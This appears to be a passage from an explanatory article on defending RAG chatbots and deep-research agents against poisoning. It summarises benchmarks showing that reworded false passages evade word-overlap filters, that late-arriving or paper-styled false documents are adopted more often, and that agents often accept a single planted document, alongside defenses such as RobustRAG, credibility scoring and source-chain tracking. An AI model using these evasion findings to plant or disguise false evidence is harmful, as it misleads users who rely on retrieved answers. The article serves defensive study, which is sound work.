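When a user wants an answer now and the chatbot can only say "not enough independent evidence," it should also give the evidence it has found so far. It could say that one blogger reports the purchase and that eleven pages repeat the post. The user then knows what to check and can ask again later.

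### Rewritten passages and missing answers

An operator may be satisfied if a chatbot gives no answer. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measures this outcome separately from false answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved documents. The benchmark contains 2,982 groups of six passages, and the passages in each group support the same wrong answer in different words.

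In one test on 500 questions, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, six false passages along with two that supported the correct answer and two others. They compared the effect of six near-identical false passages with that of six differently worded ones.

| Answer | Near-identical copies | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16% | 19% |
| The false answer the passages supported | 4% | 23% |
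| No answer | 38% | 31% |
| Some other answer | 41% | 27% |

Rewording the false passages made the model more than five times as likely to give the intended false answer. But unreworded copies kept it from answering correctly at least as often as the reworded versions did. Without false passages, the same model answered 44–47% of questions correctly on the benchmark as a whole.

A filter based on shared words caught every group of copies and none of the reworded groups. A filter that used embeddings to compare meanings caught 86% of the reworded groups, but also flagged 1.8% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic. A stricter setting caught 99% of the reworded groups and flagged 12% of the honest pairs.

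All five models in the main tests were vulnerable. Given the same mixture of passages, they gave the intended false answer to 16–22% of questions and no answer to 20–49%. The models are older, and the mixture had three false passages for every one supporting the correct answer. When the researchers checked 100 groups by hand, only 76 fully met their strict standard for supporting the false answer, so clearer false passages might have had a larger effect.

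If a system recognized the six passages as one chain, the false answer would have one report supporting it instead of six. Lee and Kim did not test this remedy, but it would at least keep an operator from easily using the "not enough independent evidence" option to block a well-supported answer.

### When several agents read the same page

A research system that sends one web page to several agents should not count their agreement as confirmation. Comparing the agents' explanations is an unreliable way to detect that they read the same source. Bara gave reports from different memos similar wording and reports from the same memo different wording. At every cutoff, the program that grouped the reports either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo. Rewording the explanations, without changing any estimate, also made the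 program's 95% range contain the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often.

A simpler option for a system's own agents is to record which document each one received and pass that record along with its reply. Bara did not test chains of agents passing along a claim, where a summary could easily lose the record.

### When one report is enough

Removing copies cannot protect a system that accepts the first false document it reads. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source research agents, each with three different models, by giving them documents that supported false conclusions on 100 research tasks. No report adopted the false conclusion when the agents had no false document, but 54.7% did when they had one. Adding more false documents made little difference, with a peak of 61.0% at three.

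Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to the number of documents than the open-source systems were. It adopted the false conclusion 27% of the time after one document and 54% after three. Linking copies could therefore help it more, if the documents shared a source.

*DRNOISE* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Adding one plausible document with a conflicting answer lowered the accuracy of four research models by 66 to 88 percentage points, even though the correct records remained available. The models often accepted the document's direct answer without working through the records.

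Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies on one of the open-source systems. They told it to treat information as unverified until it found primary or independent evidence, which lowered adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having another agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered adoption to 20–58%. Using both remedies gave 15–62%, so combining them did not always help. The checking agent searched the same collection, where it could find the false document again.

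The timing of a document's arrival mattered more than its rank in the search results. Agents adopted the document's false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when it was there from the start, but in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report. A system should therefore apply its checks again to anything it adds late.

The researchers kept only documents that five models with web search all identified as misleading. The agents, which included some of the same models, still adopted the documents' conclusions during longer tasks. This is a reason to use a separate judge that examines one claim at a time rather than a general instruction to be careful.

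Developers also need to know which step failed. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) uses paired collections of web pages, one clean and one containing false material about an invented brand. Asking an agent the same question in both can show where the false material takes effect and whether the agent later corrects itself.

### Answering from separate passages

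An older defense keeps a false passage from affecting how a model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups, has a model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword and uses only the frequent keywords to write the final response.

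RobustRAG answered 71% of one set of questions correctly when it was not under attack. It was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly whatever a limited number of malicious passages contained. In tests, it reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

The method works only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, and the main tests used one malicious passage in ten. Xiang and colleagues considered this realistic because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top search results. That assumption fails in a flood, especially in a data void. If each hotel page produced its own answer, the blogger would win by eleven answers to one.

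Grouping the pages by chain would remove the blogger's advantage, leaving one chain against one. The system would then work only if honest chains outnumbered dishonest ones, so colluding sources could still defeat it.

*PRA-RAG*, from July 2026, combines the evidence differently but has the same basic limit. It represents combinations of passages as points and looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. Its guarantee covers attacks on at most a fixed number of the retrieved passages. An operator who supplies most of the passages can move the majority of the points.

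### Weighting credibility

Credibility weighting gives less influence to information that looks unreliable. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks documents into short facts, such as "the family – owns – the hotel." A language model scores each fact's credibility from 0 to 10. The system ranks the facts by combining this score with their relevance to the question, then builds its answer from the highest-ranked ones.

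The main tests added one false document per question. In one test, Llama 3 8B with ordinary retrieval answered 49.9% of questions correctly without false documents and 19.3% with them. One version of ReliableRAG reached 53.4% with ideal credibility scores. With scores from a language model, it reached 40.3%, only slightly above the 38.6% from simply excluding low-scoring documents.

The method depends on the scoring model being able to detect false claims. It plausibly can when the claims are about famous people and places, which appear throughout its training data. But a campaign can choose a new claim about real people, such as the hotel purchase, that the model has no basis for rejecting. If the model gives the blogger's claim a high score, every rewrite can get one too.

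Scoring the type of source instead of each fact has a similar weakness. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) set these scores by hand for 120 health documents. The top results became more relevant, but average retrieval of adversarial documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28.

Operators can also imitate a trusted type of source. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the open-source agents, false documents written like research papers succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Giving papers more weight without checking that they exist would make this imitation more effective.

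### Blocking known domains

A blocklist takes few resources and can remove a known propaganda site before a model reads it, but it misses false pages on sites the system hasn't identified. A campaign can register new domains, and outside sites can repeat its claims, as many did with Pravda articles.

False material can also appear on platforms that host useful information. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined 176 questions on subjects including medicine, finance and shopping. Platforms with user-generated content supplied 17–23% of the URLs that three open research agents retrieved. They also accounted for 12.1% of the citations from commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research.

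Blocking these platforms would remove firsthand accounts along with planted ones. A system could instead treat each user's post as a separate report and trace its source. Ten posts that cite the hotel blog would join the blog's chain. A post by someone who had photographed the register entry would start a new chain, and the system could check the photograph against the register.
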